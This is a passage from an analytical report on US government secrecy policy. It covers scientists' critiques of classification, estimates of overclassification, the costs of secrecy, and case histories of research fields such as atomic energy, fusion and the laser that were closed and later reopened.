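The Pentagon numbers the stages in its research budget, starting with 6.1 for basic research. The task force used these numbers to say where secrecy should begin.

| Stage | The task force's advice |
|---|---|
| 6.1, research | Leave essentially all of it open |
| 6.2, exploratory development | Leave most of it open; allow exceptions only with formal approval and a fixed deadline |
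| 6.3, advanced development | Decide item by item; some should be open |
| 6.4 and 6.6, engineering for production and use | Protect detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques |
| After deployment | Reduce or cancel secrecy, but protect weaknesses that an enemy could exploit |

The members gave several reasons for starting classification late in a weapon's development. Others can easily find a scientific principle, but a rival would have to work out the many details in a blueprint or manufacturing technique one at a time. Companies already guard such details from competitors. Spending also becomes substantial near the blueprint stage, and a lead of a year or two is worth most when a weapon is about to enter service. Even at that stage, the members warned, secrecy might slow American engineers at least as much as it slowed a foreign government willing to use spies.

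They acknowledged that the Pentagon already agreed with them almost completely on basic research. Their proposal would therefore have made the most difference in exploratory development, where engineers first try to turn a scientific result into something useful.

The members also wanted officials to apply a new test to each decision, weighing the advantage of keeping information from a rival against the advantage of faster progress at home, and to justify each classification in writing. They would have dropped the Confidential level for research and development because they thought it hampered the ordinary exchange of information without effectively preventing leaks.

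The task force listed six areas in which it expected secrecy to continue:

- international negotiations, where privacy lets both sides consider more proposals
- plans for hypothetical emergencies
- tactical and operational plans, such as the movements of missile submarines
- intelligence whose release would expose its sources
- the size and direction of particular development efforts, for a time, as plans for production take shape
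- major weaknesses of weapons in service, above all before anyone has repaired them

Most of these are facts about what people have decided or intend to do, so keeping them secret does little harm to science. The members thought only historians had a reason to want high-level war plans declassified. They also cautioned that secrecy about weaknesses must not keep the people responsible from noticing a fault and fixing it.

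### The limits the task force stated

The task force had too little time and staff to cover the whole subject, and it examined classification in detail in only a few cases. It recommended a general philosophy and left the detailed guidelines to the Pentagon. It considered how secrecy was likely to slow American technology, but not the financial cost of security.

The members also disagreed about how far openness should go. Some thought the country would gain in the long run from complete openness, even if no other country followed. They argued, for example, that Congress and the public could judge the arms talks with Moscow better if the government published what it knew about Soviet weapons. The whole group agreed that such a policy might bring more gain than loss, but that it was not practical at the time because attitudes toward secrecy were too deeply rooted. The published proposals are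 therefore a compromise, based partly on what the members thought officials would accept.

### Bohr, Oppenheimer and Teller

One member of the task force quoted the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had said soon after the war that openness is among an open society's strongest weapons. Bohr had joined the British and American atomic project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943. In a July 1944 memorandum, he warned President Roosevelt of a postwar arms race prepared in secret. He argued that only an agreement based on trust between nations could prevent it, and that such an agreement would require governments to be open about their industrial efforts and military preparations. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, writes that Bohr met both Roosevelt and Churchill and persuaded neither.

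Bohr (1950) published the memorandum in his *Open Letter to the United Nations*, which called for "an open world". He complained that secrecy had split the world's scientists into separate camps, but his main concern was mistrust between governments. He wanted the countries that led in atomic technology to offer full mutual openness, and he thought the offer would do good even if others refused it. His argument is against national secrecy in general, so it is little help to an official deciding which of two reports to classify.

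J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the wartime Los Alamos laboratory. According to Wellerstein, his 1943 rules for the laboratory were a compromise between the free exchange most of the scientists wanted and the strict need-to-know rule of General Leslie Groves, who headed the Manhattan Project. In a 1947 lecture, reprinted in *The Open Mind* (Oppenheimer, 1955), he described how secrecy limits a research program. A secret project must hire people and tell them what they need to know before it can find out whether they have any ideas. If the problem is public, people outside the government may start thinking about it, write a paper or try an experiment. He doubted that the atomic program could employ even a tenth of the country's chemists, so most of the available talent would always be outside it.

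Oppenheimer also suspected that, in problems ranging from weapons to raw materials, "what we are keeping secret are some ideas that aren't right", and that describing the unsolved problems openly would attract better ideas. He recognized that learning the Americans were stuck could comfort a rival. He also said that keeping the design of the Hanford reactors, which made plutonium, completely secret had never been controversial. His argument applies best to problems on which insiders have stopped making progress, and much less to a working design.

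By 1953 he was more concerned about policy. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Americans did not make good decisions when only a few people knew the essential facts, and he asked officials to be candid about the arms race. He could not give his audience the supporting numbers because they were secret.

Teller argued against secrecy for more than forty years. In July 1945 he declined to join his colleague Leo Szilard's petition against using the bomb, and wrote that the only cause he felt entitled to take up was lifting the secrecy around the broad issues of their work. The Harvard Crimson's *Teller Asks Release Of Secrets by U.S.* reported a 1963 talk in which he urged the country to "unilaterally abandon secrecy", though he would have kept detailed blueprints and the deployment of weapons secret. He wanted the government to stop classifying whole areas of research and to prove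 that a project needed secrecy, instead of requiring scientists to explain why their work should be open before they could publish it.

Teller set out a full proposal in 1982 in *The Secrecy Charade*, an article for the magazine *Reason*. All classified material would become public automatically after one year, with rare exceptions that the president would have to order personally. The government would prosecute violations severely during that year, which he thought it could do if it had far fewer secrets to protect. He distinguished a law of nature from know-how. He argued that a secret someone can give away in a few sentences will not last, but that complicated information is hard to pass on, and industry had long kept its methods private. He admitted that his plan was oversimplified.

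Teller said that American security officers once tried to stop a Soviet visitor from describing a Soviet advance to Americans without clearances. Secret American laboratories already knew of the advance, and Teller thought other scientists could easily have guessed it.

Some of Teller's other claims are much harder to test. He believed that the Soviets knew nearly all American secrets and that intelligence agencies concealed their losses to appear efficient. If the agencies did conceal them, the lack of public evidence does not disprove his belief, but the belief then rests only on his word. He also had a stake in openness, because he wanted the United States to build missile defenses and complained in the same article that secrecy kept their supporters from explaining them to the public.

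### The Energy Department's openness initiative

In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, whose department makes nuclear weapons, began an Openness Initiative. She disclosed that the government had kept a fifth of all American nuclear tests secret, and she released information on plutonium production and fusion research. The department then held 28 public meetings. Russia responded in 1996 with the first official list of Soviet nuclear tests, and its atomic energy minister cited the American list in the foreword. Bohr had hoped for this kind of exchange, though it came after the Cold War had ended.

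O'Leary asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and its research arm, the National Research Council, formed a committee of lawyers, scientists and others under the lawyer Richard Meserve. The committee's 1995 report, *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification*, urged the department to build "high fences around narrow areas", meaning strict security for a few sharply defined subjects and little or none for the rest. It recommended keeping information secret only if the damage from disclosure demonstrably outweighed both the public benefit and the cost of protection.

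Much like Oppenheimer, the committee argued that nobody can know in advance who will have a valuable idea, so limiting the number of people who see a problem limits progress on it. The members said that the indirect costs of secrecy, in lost productivity and accountability, were very hard to quantify, but thought they were probably several times the direct costs. They also described a "ratchet effect", in which caution always favors secrecy because officials can later correct a mistaken classification but usually cannot undo a mistaken release.

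The committee reported one piece of evidence that classification had worked. United Nations inspectors in Iraq had found a large nuclear weapons program but, according to the committee, saw no sign that the Iraqis knew much Restricted Data. This seems to contradict the Seitz Task Force's belief that vital secrets rarely last beyond a year. Both could be right, since the task force was thinking mainly of the Soviet Union, whose spies and scientists were far better than Iraq's. The committee thought that a single case offered little guidance about the whole system.

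The Department of Energy then had about 50 technical and policy experts, led by Albert Narath, a former president of Sandia National Laboratories, review more than 50 headquarters classification guides subject by subject. The department's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) recommended declassifying 62 topics and guarding another 137 more strictly. Narath's group thus applied both parts of the advice about high fences to specific topics, while the Seitz Task Force had discussed it only in general terms.

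Narath's group also explained more carefully than Seitz's why some secrets last, by sorting information into three kinds:

- Subjective information reflects human decisions, such as a military plan or a shipping date. An adversary cannot work it out independently, so strict control can protect it fully.
- Scientific information describes nature, and any skilled investigator can find it. Secrecy can only delay this, for as long as the work takes.
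- Technical information is a way of making or doing something. Often several ways will serve, so an adversary may search for a long time without finding the American method, or may quickly find a different one that works as well.

In the formula, independent discovery raises p0 quickly for scientific information, unpredictably for technical information and not at all for plans. But the group allowed for exceptions. Although nuclear test results are facts of nature, they can stay secret for a long time because few countries can repeat the tests. A breakthrough may also be easier to protect than steady progress along a familiar line. These exceptions weaken the task force's rule that research should be open and production secret, because they depend on how hard a result is to reproduce rather than on its stage of development.

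The group found specific harm from needless restrictions. Secrecy about which materials went to which weapons sites had complicated waste disposal. Controls on unclassified information about plutonium extraction had in some cases limited the spread of cleanup technology while doing little to prevent nuclear proliferation. The group also said that computer codes had once deserved protection partly because only weapons laboratories had large computers, but by then others had them too. However, the group wanted reviewers to err toward protecting information about weapon design.

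### Old secrets and new adversaries

In August 1997 a Secretary of Energy Advisory Board panel, also chaired by Meserve, reported on the whole initiative in *Responsible Openness* (1997). The report called for prompt action on the Narath group's recommendations. It repeated the argument that guarding too much dilutes protection of the "crown jewels", but gave no case in which this had happened. It said that none of the recent spy cases had involved the department.

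The panel did give a strong argument against fast automatic declassification. After the 1991 war, inspectors found that Iraq had been enriching uranium with machines based on the calutron, an American design from the 1940s that uses large magnets. The nuclear powers had considered the method obsolete for decades. Iraq chose it because it suited inexperienced engineers, who went back to the original design when their attempts to improve some key parts failed. If the calutron details they used were already public, the episode fits the National Research Council's finding that Iraq had little access to Restricted Data.

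A time limit of one to five years on secrecy makes sense against an advanced rival that will soon make the discovery itself, but much less sense against a poor country or a terrorist group, for whom an old and simple design may be more useful than a new one. Seitz and Teller assumed an advanced rival. Teller had considered terrorists too, but thought that building a bomb would take highly gifted people and $20–30 million, and that others would notice. The 1990s panels still preferred fewer secrets but dropped the idea that nearly all of them should expire quickly.

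### The JASON study of 2004

JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, found that classification rules were so rigid that soldiers and officials avoided them, according to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004). Imagery from Predator drones over Iraq was unclassified and protected only by improvised practices, and people often gave documents too low a marking to make them easier to carry between meetings. Excessive secrecy had therefore led to too little protection for some information. The JASON scientists described this under-marking as well known, but the published excerpts don't include figures on how common it was.

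The JASON scientists proposed that the government stop trying to minimize risk and instead decide how many secret documents it could tolerate losing in a year, then share information as widely as that limit allowed. The Washington Times (2004) reported that they wanted to judge the risk of each transaction, so that showing a document once on a secure screen would count as less risky than handing over a paper copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one screen viewing has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing a secret and one paper copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the government accepts one expected loss a year, it can allow 100,000 viewings or 1,000 copies.

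The plan requires someone to estimate those chances, but officials know only about the leaks they detect, as the Coolidge committee had pointed out in 1956. The JASON scientists also did not consider how secrecy serves agencies' political interests, or what obstacles their plan would face. J. William Leonard, who ran the government's secrecy oversight office, broadly agreed with the criticism but distinguished the battlefield from the bureaucracy in Washington. He added that the rules specify what agencies may classify but do not require them to classify it.

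### Weighing the scientists' testimony

These scientists had seen secret programs from the inside, which most critics could not do. They also came from different political camps. Oppenheimer had opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb and Teller had campaigned for it, but they agreed that secrecy kept useful ideas out of weapons research. The National Research Council committee observed that access to secrets gave people in the weapons complex prestige, so some of these scientists were also arguing against their own advantage.

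But scientists earn their reputations by publishing, and they learn early that open criticism improves research. So they were likely to notice how secrecy harms research, and may have given less thought to the sources that a careless release could expose. The Energy Department had its own motive for openness in the 1990s, because it needed public trust to choose sites for nuclear waste and new facilities. Seitz's later career shows that a distinguished physicist is not necessarily a neutral judge. *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy*, a notice of his death from the Federation of American Scientists, mentions medical research that the tobacco industry paid for.

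The agreement between panels is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their members and sources overlapped. Meserve chaired both the 1995 committee and the 1997 advisory panel, and Thomas Cotton was a member of both. Narath belonged to the panel that praised the review he had led, and that review had drawn on the 1995 report. These were capable people refining a shared view, so their reports should count as fewer than three independent findings.

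The more serious weakness is that none of the panels compared similar research programs that had different levels of secrecy. The scientists could describe how secrecy did harm, for instance by keeping a capable reviewer out of a program, but they could not tell how much faster the work would have gone in the open. Their testimony is therefore good evidence that these harms occur, but weak evidence for numbers such as one year or 90 percent.

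Scientists' impressions of how secrecy affects recruiting can depend heavily on when they are writing. In 1970, during the Cold War, the Seitz Task Force reported that secrecy was driving the best scientists away from weapons laboratories. The 1997 advisory panel thought new recruits might find life "behind the fence" less desirable than people had during the Cold War.

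## Counts, audits and cost estimates of classification

Most of the figures people quote for the overclassified share of government secrets, including the Seitz Task Force's 90 percent, are opinions. They range from about 1 percent to 99 percent. Measuring the share would require competent reviewers to judge a random sample of classified documents from every agency against a stated standard. None of the well-known estimates meets all of these conditions.

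### Estimates from 1 percent to 99 percent

The Moynihan Commission collected four of the six estimates below. Goitein and Shapiro report the 50 percent figure, and the highest comes from the CIA's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure*, an internal study from the mid-1970s that the agency released in 2012.

| Who judged | When | Basis | Overclassified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) | 1992 | Review of nearly 11,000 documents | 1.5 percent, and another 1.7 percent "questionable" |
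| Defense Department inspector general | 1995 | White paper on the department | No figure; process "fundamentally sound" |
| Senior Defense Department official | George W. Bush's presidency | Opinion | 50 percent |
| Staff of two House subcommittees | 1985 | Proposal for a new system | About 90 percent |
| Rodney McDaniel, former executive secretary of the National Security Council | Published 1991 | Opinion | 90 percent |
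| William Florence, retired Air Force classification official | Early 1970s | Opinion, on a strict reading of the order | 99 percent |

ISOO's estimates of overclassification vary. Its director, Steven Garfinkel, told Congress in 1982 that about 5 percent of the documents ISOO reviewed clearly did not merit classification. In 1996 he told the Moynihan Commission's staff that the problem was between 5 and 10 percent "at most". The Commission summarized the office's position as 1 to 10 percent. The Defense Department's inspector general gave no percentage, but concluded that needless classification was not the reason the department held so many secrets.

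Being an insider does not explain the gap between the judgments. The two lowest came from offices that either oversaw the system or belonged to the department under review, which is a reason to suspect leniency, but McDaniel and Florence had also worked inside the system.

Only ISOO gave the number of documents it had examined. If it drew them at random, the sampling error on the 3.2 percent it found wrong or questionable would be only about 0.3 percentage points. A bigger problem is that reviewers can miss overclassification. Most documents are derivative, so if a guide classifies too much, every document that follows it faithfully can still pass the review.

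The House staff proposed a new classification system and estimated that nine-tenths of existing classified material would no longer qualify under it. A document in that nine-tenths could still comply fully with the rules of 1985, so their estimate is closer to the second sense of overclassification, in which secrecy does more harm than it prevents. McDaniel said that only a tenth of classification was for the "legitimate protection of secrets", which could fit either sense.

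Florence said that he was applying the executive order itself, so different definitions of overclassification do not fully explain the gap between his 99 percent and ISOO's 1.5 percent. The two judgments were made twenty years apart, but both orders used a damage test, and strict and lenient readers can disagree about its result for almost any document.

### One thousand imaginary documents

A simple example shows how the same documents can yield both 10 percent and 90 percent. Imagine 1,000 classified documents of three kinds.

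| Documents | Could disclosure do damage? | Does secrecy protect more than it costs? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | No |
| 800 | Yes | No |
| 100 | Yes | Yes |

Of the 1,000 documents, the first 100 fail the damage test, like the cable about the wedding in Dagestan. The next 800 pass it, but keeping them secret does more harm than good, as with the item in the first section, whose secrecy did 10 units of good and 15 of harm. For the last 100, secrecy does more good than harm. Two reviewers can therefore correctly report different error rates for the same documents. An inspector who applies the order finds 100 mistakes, or 10 percent, and a critic who asks whether secrecy does more good than harm finds 900, or 90 percent.

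The same gap can appear when both people use the legal standard but one counts documents and the other counts paragraphs. Suppose that 1,000 documents of ten paragraphs each are classified in full, and that 900 of them contain a single paragraph that could do damage while the other 100 contain none. By document, 10 percent are overclassified. By paragraph, 9,100 out of 10,000 are, or 91 percent. The CIA study described how a secret item that made up 1 percent of a document determined the marking of the whole, and the agency was not marking paragraphs separately as the rules then called for. Inspectors now check that each portion is marked separately, so the choice of unit should matter less than it did.

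The date matters as well, because a document that an official rightly classified in 1975 may look overclassified to a reviewer in 1985.

The example shows only that low and high estimates can both be true. The 800 is invented, and none of the six estimates offers a way to find the real number. That would require valuing both the harm that secrecy prevents and the work it prevents, which is much harder than checking a document against a guide.

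### Inspector general reviews and recent inspections

Congress sought better evidence with the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010. It required the inspectors general of agencies with original classifiers to evaluate their agencies twice, by September 2013 and September 2016. They had to assess whether officials had adopted and followed the rules, and identify practices that might be contributing to persistent misclassification. The Act did not require them to estimate what share of classified material was overclassified.

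In the first round of reviews, the Justice Department's inspector general found no sign of widespread misclassification in a small sample of documents, but found that officials persistently misunderstood parts of the process. In September 2016 the State Department's inspector general criticized the department's statistics, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2016). The department's survey had left out documents created in the Office of the Secretary, and nobody had validated the resulting estimates. These reviews show where the rules fail better than they show how much is overclassified.

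ISOO now puts much of its effort into classification guides. For fiscal year 2023, ISOO (2024) reported on 38 guides from eight agencies, including the CIA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites. It found 70 percent deficient in at least one required element. About a third did not give a classification level for each item of information, and 13 percent left out the reason for classifying some or all items. Sixteen percent had not been reviewed in more than five years. An item with no stated reason may still be properly classified, but an employee or inspector has no way to check.

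According to the Information Security Oversight Office's report for fiscal year 2024, inspectors visited five agencies, read 161 classified documents and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent of them. That figure is not an overclassification rate, because most of the errors the report describes concern paperwork. The most common was a missing list of sources on a document that cited "multiple sources". Others involved the wrong classification duration or a faulty line naming the classifier. Inspectors also checked whether documents were over- or underclassified, but the report gives no separate figure for either.

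The sample is also a poor guide to the whole government. Four of the five agencies mainly used other agencies' secrets, and inspectors had trouble finding documents to read. One agency had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but most turned out to be email replies or forwards. Inspections of agencies that create few secrets reveal little about the Defense Department and the CIA, which accounted for more than 80 percent of all classification in the 1990s.

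The 2024 inspectors also asked who needed the power to classify. Nineteen agencies reported 1,661 original classifiers, fewer than half as many as in 2004. At one agency, four of these officials had not made a classification decision in nearly 15 years. ISOO concluded that many classifiers did not need the power for their agencies' work. Unused authority does no harm by itself, which is one reason counting classifiers is a poor way to measure secrecy.

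### Appeals and internal challenges

People outside the government can ask an agency to review a particular record for declassification. Goitein and Shapiro found that agencies released at least some of the requested material 92 percent of the time. Requesters who are refused can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the main security agencies, the Justice Department and the National Archives. *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019), a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, cites an earlier finding that the panel upheld agencies in full only 7 percent of the time.

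In fiscal year 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals, covering 33 documents. It released 20 documents in full and 6 in part, and upheld the agencies' decisions on the other 7. The 20 documents released in full made up only 140 of the 436 pages, while the 6 released in part made up 258.

These rates are much higher than any inspector's, but the two are not comparable, because requesters choose records they think they can win and a single released sentence counts as a partial success. Many of the records are also old. In a 2024 case about American involvement in Laos in 1961, the panel released papers that had been entirely secret. That decision shows that the papers no longer needed protection, but not that the official who classified them was wrong. The panel is also slow. About 1,200 appeals were waiting, and at the 2024 pace, counting the 44 appeals it closed without a decision, clearing them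 would take about 20 years even if no new ones arrived.

Employees with clearances can challenge a classification. FAS (2017) reported that they filed 954 challenges in 2016 and that about 17 percent succeeded, compared with more than 40 percent the year before. More than half of the challenges came from a single military headquarters, Pacific Command, and only one came from the Justice Department. About a quarter of agencies had no program for challenges, although the rules require one. Agencies made some 55 million derivative classification decisions in 2016, or roughly 58,000 for every challenge. The success rate depends so heavily on who files challenges that it cannot be used to estimate the error rate across the government.

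### A computational study of declassified cables

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), the Columbia University historian Matthew Connelly and his colleagues used machine learning to predict which of nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s officials had classified. Cables about international negotiations or military operations were more likely to be classified, as were those between senior officials. The software found 90 percent of the classified cables and wrongly flagged fewer than 11 percent of the unclassified ones.

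Suppose 200 of 1,000 cables were classified. At those rates the software would flag 180 of the 200 and as many as 88 of the 800 open cables. The 20 classified cables it missed might be harmless ones that someone classified out of habit, and some of the 88 might be sensitive ones that someone left open. When the researchers read the cables on which the software and the officials disagreed, they found many examples of both overclassification and underclassification.

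This method can examine far more documents than any team of inspectors, and it applies the same procedure to each one. But the software learned from the officials' own decisions, so it can find a cable that they treated differently from similar ones, but not a whole subject that they overclassified. The data also excluded cables that were still classified. The study is therefore better evidence of officials' inconsistency than of how much they overclassified. The researchers recommended testing how often officials agree when they judge the same material. Such a test would show how much of the difference between 1.5 and 99 percent comes from the vagueness of the standard.

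### Counting classification decisions

Until 2017, ISOO published yearly counts of classification decisions. Agencies reported 260,678 original decisions for fiscal year 2001 and 351,150 for 2004, according to ISOO's *Report to the President 2004*. By 2012 the count had fallen to 73,477, down 42 percent from the year before (FAS 2013). In 2016 it was 39,240, the lowest since records began in 1980 and 89 percent below the 2004 figure. It rose to 58,501 in 2017.

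Derivative decisions, by contrast, rose for most of this time. *Executive Office Reports that Classification Is Declining*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, traces an increase from nearly 6 million in 1996 to 95 million in 2012. The main reason was that agencies had begun to count electronic records. The National Archives gave the total for 2016 as 55,206,368, but the method does not support that precision. Agencies sample their own output for some period and extrapolate, and ISOO has acknowledged that the results are hard to collect and analyze accurately. The Moynihan Commission had already called the 1995 total of 3.5 million an extremely rough estimate. A single decision can also cover anything from a one-page memo to a report of several hundred pages.

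William Cira, then ISOO's acting director, defended the method to FAS after the State Department audit, saying that an actual count was not feasible and that agencies had long used the same technique consistently. Consistency is a fair defense of the trend in original decisions, because leaving out the same office every year does not distort the direction of change. But it does not work for derivative decisions, because the expansion to electronic records changed what agencies were counting.

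Even a real fall in original decisions may not mean less secrecy. Some agencies told the Moynihan Commission that they were making fewer original decisions because they relied more on classification guides, which turn later uses of an item into derivative decisions. The information is still classified, though fewer officials make the original decisions. FAS thought the record low of 2016 probably reflected a real reduction in the scope of secrecy, provided that the errors in the data had stayed about the same. It also noted that the count treats an important secret and an administrative detail alike.

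None of these totals measures how many classification decisions were justified. If agencies made 90 percent fewer original decisions, the count would look just as encouraging whether they had cut unjustified decisions or justified ones.

### What secrecy costs in dollars

In the 1990s, Congress ordered the first surveys of what agencies spend to protect classified information. The Moynihan Commission reported that in fiscal year 1995 the government spent about $2.7 billion and industry more than $2.9 billion, or $5.6 billion together. *Secrecy Conceals Some Classification Costs* (Aftergood, 2009) put the total for 2008 at $9.85 billion. In 2016 the government spent $16.89 billion and industry $1.27 billion. In 2017 they spent $18.39 billion and $1.49 billion, nearly $20 billion in total.

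The total was about three and a half times as large in 2017 as in 1995. Consumer prices rose by about 60 percent over that period, so the total slightly more than doubled in real terms. The survey data are too incomplete for a more precise comparison. The 1995 figure excludes the CIA, which would not give its costs in unclassified form, and Aftergood noted that agencies were still keeping some costs secret in 2009. A completed CIA cost form, released in 2021 as CIA's *Agency Security Classification Costs Estimates*, has a Secret marking.

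The estimates for industry are even weaker. In 1989, a trade association used data from 14 large firms to estimate that industry spent $13.8 billion a year protecting national security information. The 1995 estimate, based on 23 companies, was about a fifth of that. Defense spending fell by much less after the Cold War, so most of the difference probably comes from the method.

No comparable total exists after 2017, because ISOO dropped the cost figures from its next report. It later asked agencies only about parts of the cost, such as investigating people for security clearances. They reported $1.5 billion for fiscal year 2021, $714 million for 2022, just under $300 million for 2023 and $983 million for 2024. In its report for 2023, ISOO wrote that agencies were probably counting differently each year, which made estimating costs "useless".

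Even an accurate count of needless classification decisions would not give the cost of overclassification. Dividing the government's $18.39 billion in classification spending by the 49 million derivative decisions of 2017 gives about $375 each, but the saving from each document left open could be far below that average. The money also protects secrets from earlier years, and much of it pays for guards, computer networks and clearances that an agency would still need if it classified half as much. Spending totals do show how the money is divided. Sokolski's *Over-classification* (2023) compares the more than $18 billion spent on the classification system in 2016 with about $100 million spent on declassification, a ratio of 180 to 1.

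The government's cost form covers what an agency pays for directly, such as personnel security, physical security, computer protection and declassification. The 1995 surveys left out counterintelligence and the protection of sensitive unclassified information. Other costs appear in no security budget. Sokolski describes how American troops in Afghanistan bought lower-resolution commercial pictures because the government had classified its satellite imagery too highly for them to share with allied soldiers. The price of those pictures would count as ordinary military spending, with no record of the lost detail.

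The dollar figures cover only handling, one of the costs that make up C in the first section's formula, and their largest omission is lost research. The Moynihan Commission wrote that such intangible costs were difficult or impossible to quantify precisely, but that any serious evaluation of secrecy had to include them. The National Research Council committee guessed that one department's indirect costs were several times its direct ones. If that held across the government, and "several" meant three, the hidden cost in 2017 would have been about $60 billion.

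An agency can record what it pays for a safe, but not the experiment an outside chemist would have suggested after reading a secret report, so better accounting would not measure the research lost to secrecy. Estimating this loss requires comparing what scientists or inventors did under secrecy with what similar people did without it.

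## Case histories: research fields closed and reopened

Scientists who argue against classification often point to fields that the government closed and later reopened, and say that progress sped up afterward. These histories let readers compare secret and open work, but money, customers and the end of a war can also speed up a field, and they often came at about the same time as the reopening.

### The Tolman Committee and atomic research

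On November 2, 1945, General Groves asked seven leading scientists of the Manhattan Project which of its secrets the government should release. The physicist Richard Tolman led the group, which included Oppenheimer and reported in fifteen days. Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who helped run the resulting declassification program, described its reasoning in *Physics Today* in 1950.

The Tolman Committee thought the right amount of secrecy depended on how soon war might come. If war was likely within five or ten years, close control of much scientific information was probably justified. But the members believed that the same policy would weaken the country "disastrously" over about twenty years, because American strength would by then depend on the free development of science. They favored releasing information that outsiders already knew, could easily work out, or could use to advance American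 science and industry, but weighed these reasons against any harm to the country's military or international position. They sorted the project's information into three classes.

| Class | Advice | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | Release at once | Fluorine chemistry, elementary chain-reaction theory, most medical research |
| II | Release when international events allow | Nuclear properties of key isotopes, operation of plants that made bomb material |
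| III | Keep until the threat of atomic war recedes | Weapon design, stockpiles, production figures |

In January 1946 the committee added that the government could release a few whole fields without reviewing each paper. Groves approved the recommendations in March, but the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the project, did not officially recognize any unclassified areas of research until September 1948. Manley blamed the delay on a postwar panic in which people wanted complete secrecy for anything connected with the atom. Until the commission acted, scientists in the program had reason to suspect that all their work was secret from the start, and they had to send each paper through review before publishing it.

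In 1949 the Commission declassified 1,250 papers, and laboratories handled 60 percent of them without the central office. Information was therefore reaching outsiders, but the number of papers released is not evidence that research went faster. Nobody counted the discoveries that outsiders made with the information, and some papers may have reported work already several years old.

### Microwaves, computers and the transistor

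The war also produced much secret research on microwave radar and electronic computing, which most engineers without a war contract could not see. After the war, the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published its radar methods in more than two dozen volumes. The Army announced its ENIAC computer in February 1946, and people who had worked on it taught a course on computer design that summer.

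The Defense Science Board's 1970 task force under Seitz wrote that the 1946 decision to release wartime results had "uniformly and greatly" raised the American lead in both fields. It gave the claim one sentence and no evidence. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter of Quist's handbook, repeats the claim in nearly the same words, so the two count as one opinion.

It is plausible that publishing wartime research gave the United States its lead, but other developments around 1946 could also explain it. The war had trained thousands of engineers who were now free to join companies or universities. The armed services continued to fund a large part of American computer research in the 1950s. German and Japanese industry lay in ruins, which would have increased the American lead even if every wartime report had stayed secret. The lead is also a poor measure of the benefit of openness,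 because foreign engineers could read the published volumes too. Openness more likely sped up the whole field than helped one country pull ahead.

Britain kept its wartime codebreaking computer, Colossus, secret until the 1970s. The mathematician Max Newman, who had led the section that used Colossus, moved to the University of Manchester, where in 1948 engineers ran the first computer to store its program in electronic memory. So the secrecy did not stop people who knew Colossus from applying what they had learned. Britain later fell behind the United States in computing, but it also had far less money to spend.

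The transistor, which replaced the vacuum tube in electronics, was secret only briefly. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, made the first one in December 1947 and announced it in mid-1948. AT&T then sold licenses to other companies, and in 1952 it taught their engineers to make transistors. One licensee, Texas Instruments, put the first silicon transistors on the market in 1954. Seitz's task force thought it "highly questionable" that the technology would have developed equally well in secret.

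No government closed this field, so there is no secret period to compare with the open one. The lack of classification was also only part of the reason the transistor spread. AT&T could have kept its manufacturing methods as trade secrets, but as a regulated monopoly facing an antitrust suit, it had a motive to share them. The armed services were also major early customers, and their orders sustained manufacturers while transistors were still expensive.

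### Civilian nuclear reactors

The Tolman Committee wanted to release elementary reactor theory and the general features of small reactors so that more people would understand them and perhaps build some. It assigned Class II to the theory and operation of the units that made bomb material. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then forbade exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until certain conditions were met. In June 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission declared that basic science should be free unless it related directly to weapons, but Manley noted that much reactor information was still classified. These rules kept foreign engineers, and most American companies that did not work for the Commission, out of the field.

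The government declassified much of the field in the mid-1950s, and scientists from many countries, including the Soviet Union, compared results at a conference in Geneva in 1955. According to Seitz's task force, research on peaceful reactors then "accelerated remarkably" at home and abroad.

At almost the same time, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had allowed private companies to own and operate reactors for the first time, with a government license. Without permission to build reactors, companies would have had little reason to invest, even if they could read every reactor report. Because the government gave up its monopoly and much of its secrecy within a couple of years, the acceleration does not show which change mattered more. Secret work also supplied part of the technology. Engineers had developed the pressurized-water reactor for Navy submarines under Rickover, and they adapted it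 for the first large American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

Openness can also be one-sided. Quist quotes Seitz and Wigner's warning after the Geneva conference that the United States would find it very hard to stay ahead if the Soviets learned everything the Americans knew but hid their own discoveries. Fifteen years later, Seitz's task force nonetheless recommended far less secrecy.

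### Fusion and the laser

In the 1950s, American, British and Soviet scientists each tried in secret to generate power from fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms. In 1956 Igor Kurchatov, head of the Soviet atomic program, surprised British physicists at their Harwell laboratory by lecturing openly on the Soviet work. The United States and Britain opened most of their research in 1958, and the three countries found that they had separately tried some of the same ways of confining hot gas with magnets.

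Opening fusion research let scientists check results from other countries, though the physics was much harder than the early researchers had hoped and no power station followed. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported that the tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic device, held its gas far better than other devices. Many Western physicists doubted the measurements, so in 1969 a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed them. Laboratories around the world soon switched to tokamaks. A secret result could hardly have had that effect, since nobody outside the Soviet program could have tested it.

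Laser fusion uses powerful beams to crush a pellet of fuel. Parts of this research stayed classified for decades because the process resembles what happens inside a hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department declassified much of it in 1993 as part of its openness initiative.

Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia University, wrote down a design for a laser in 1957. The company he joined won a Pentagon contract of about $1 million to develop it, and the Pentagon classified the project. Gould could not get a clearance because of his earlier ties to Marxists, so the company's scientists worked on his idea without his full participation. In 1960 Theodore Maiman of Hughes Research Laboratories built the first working laser.

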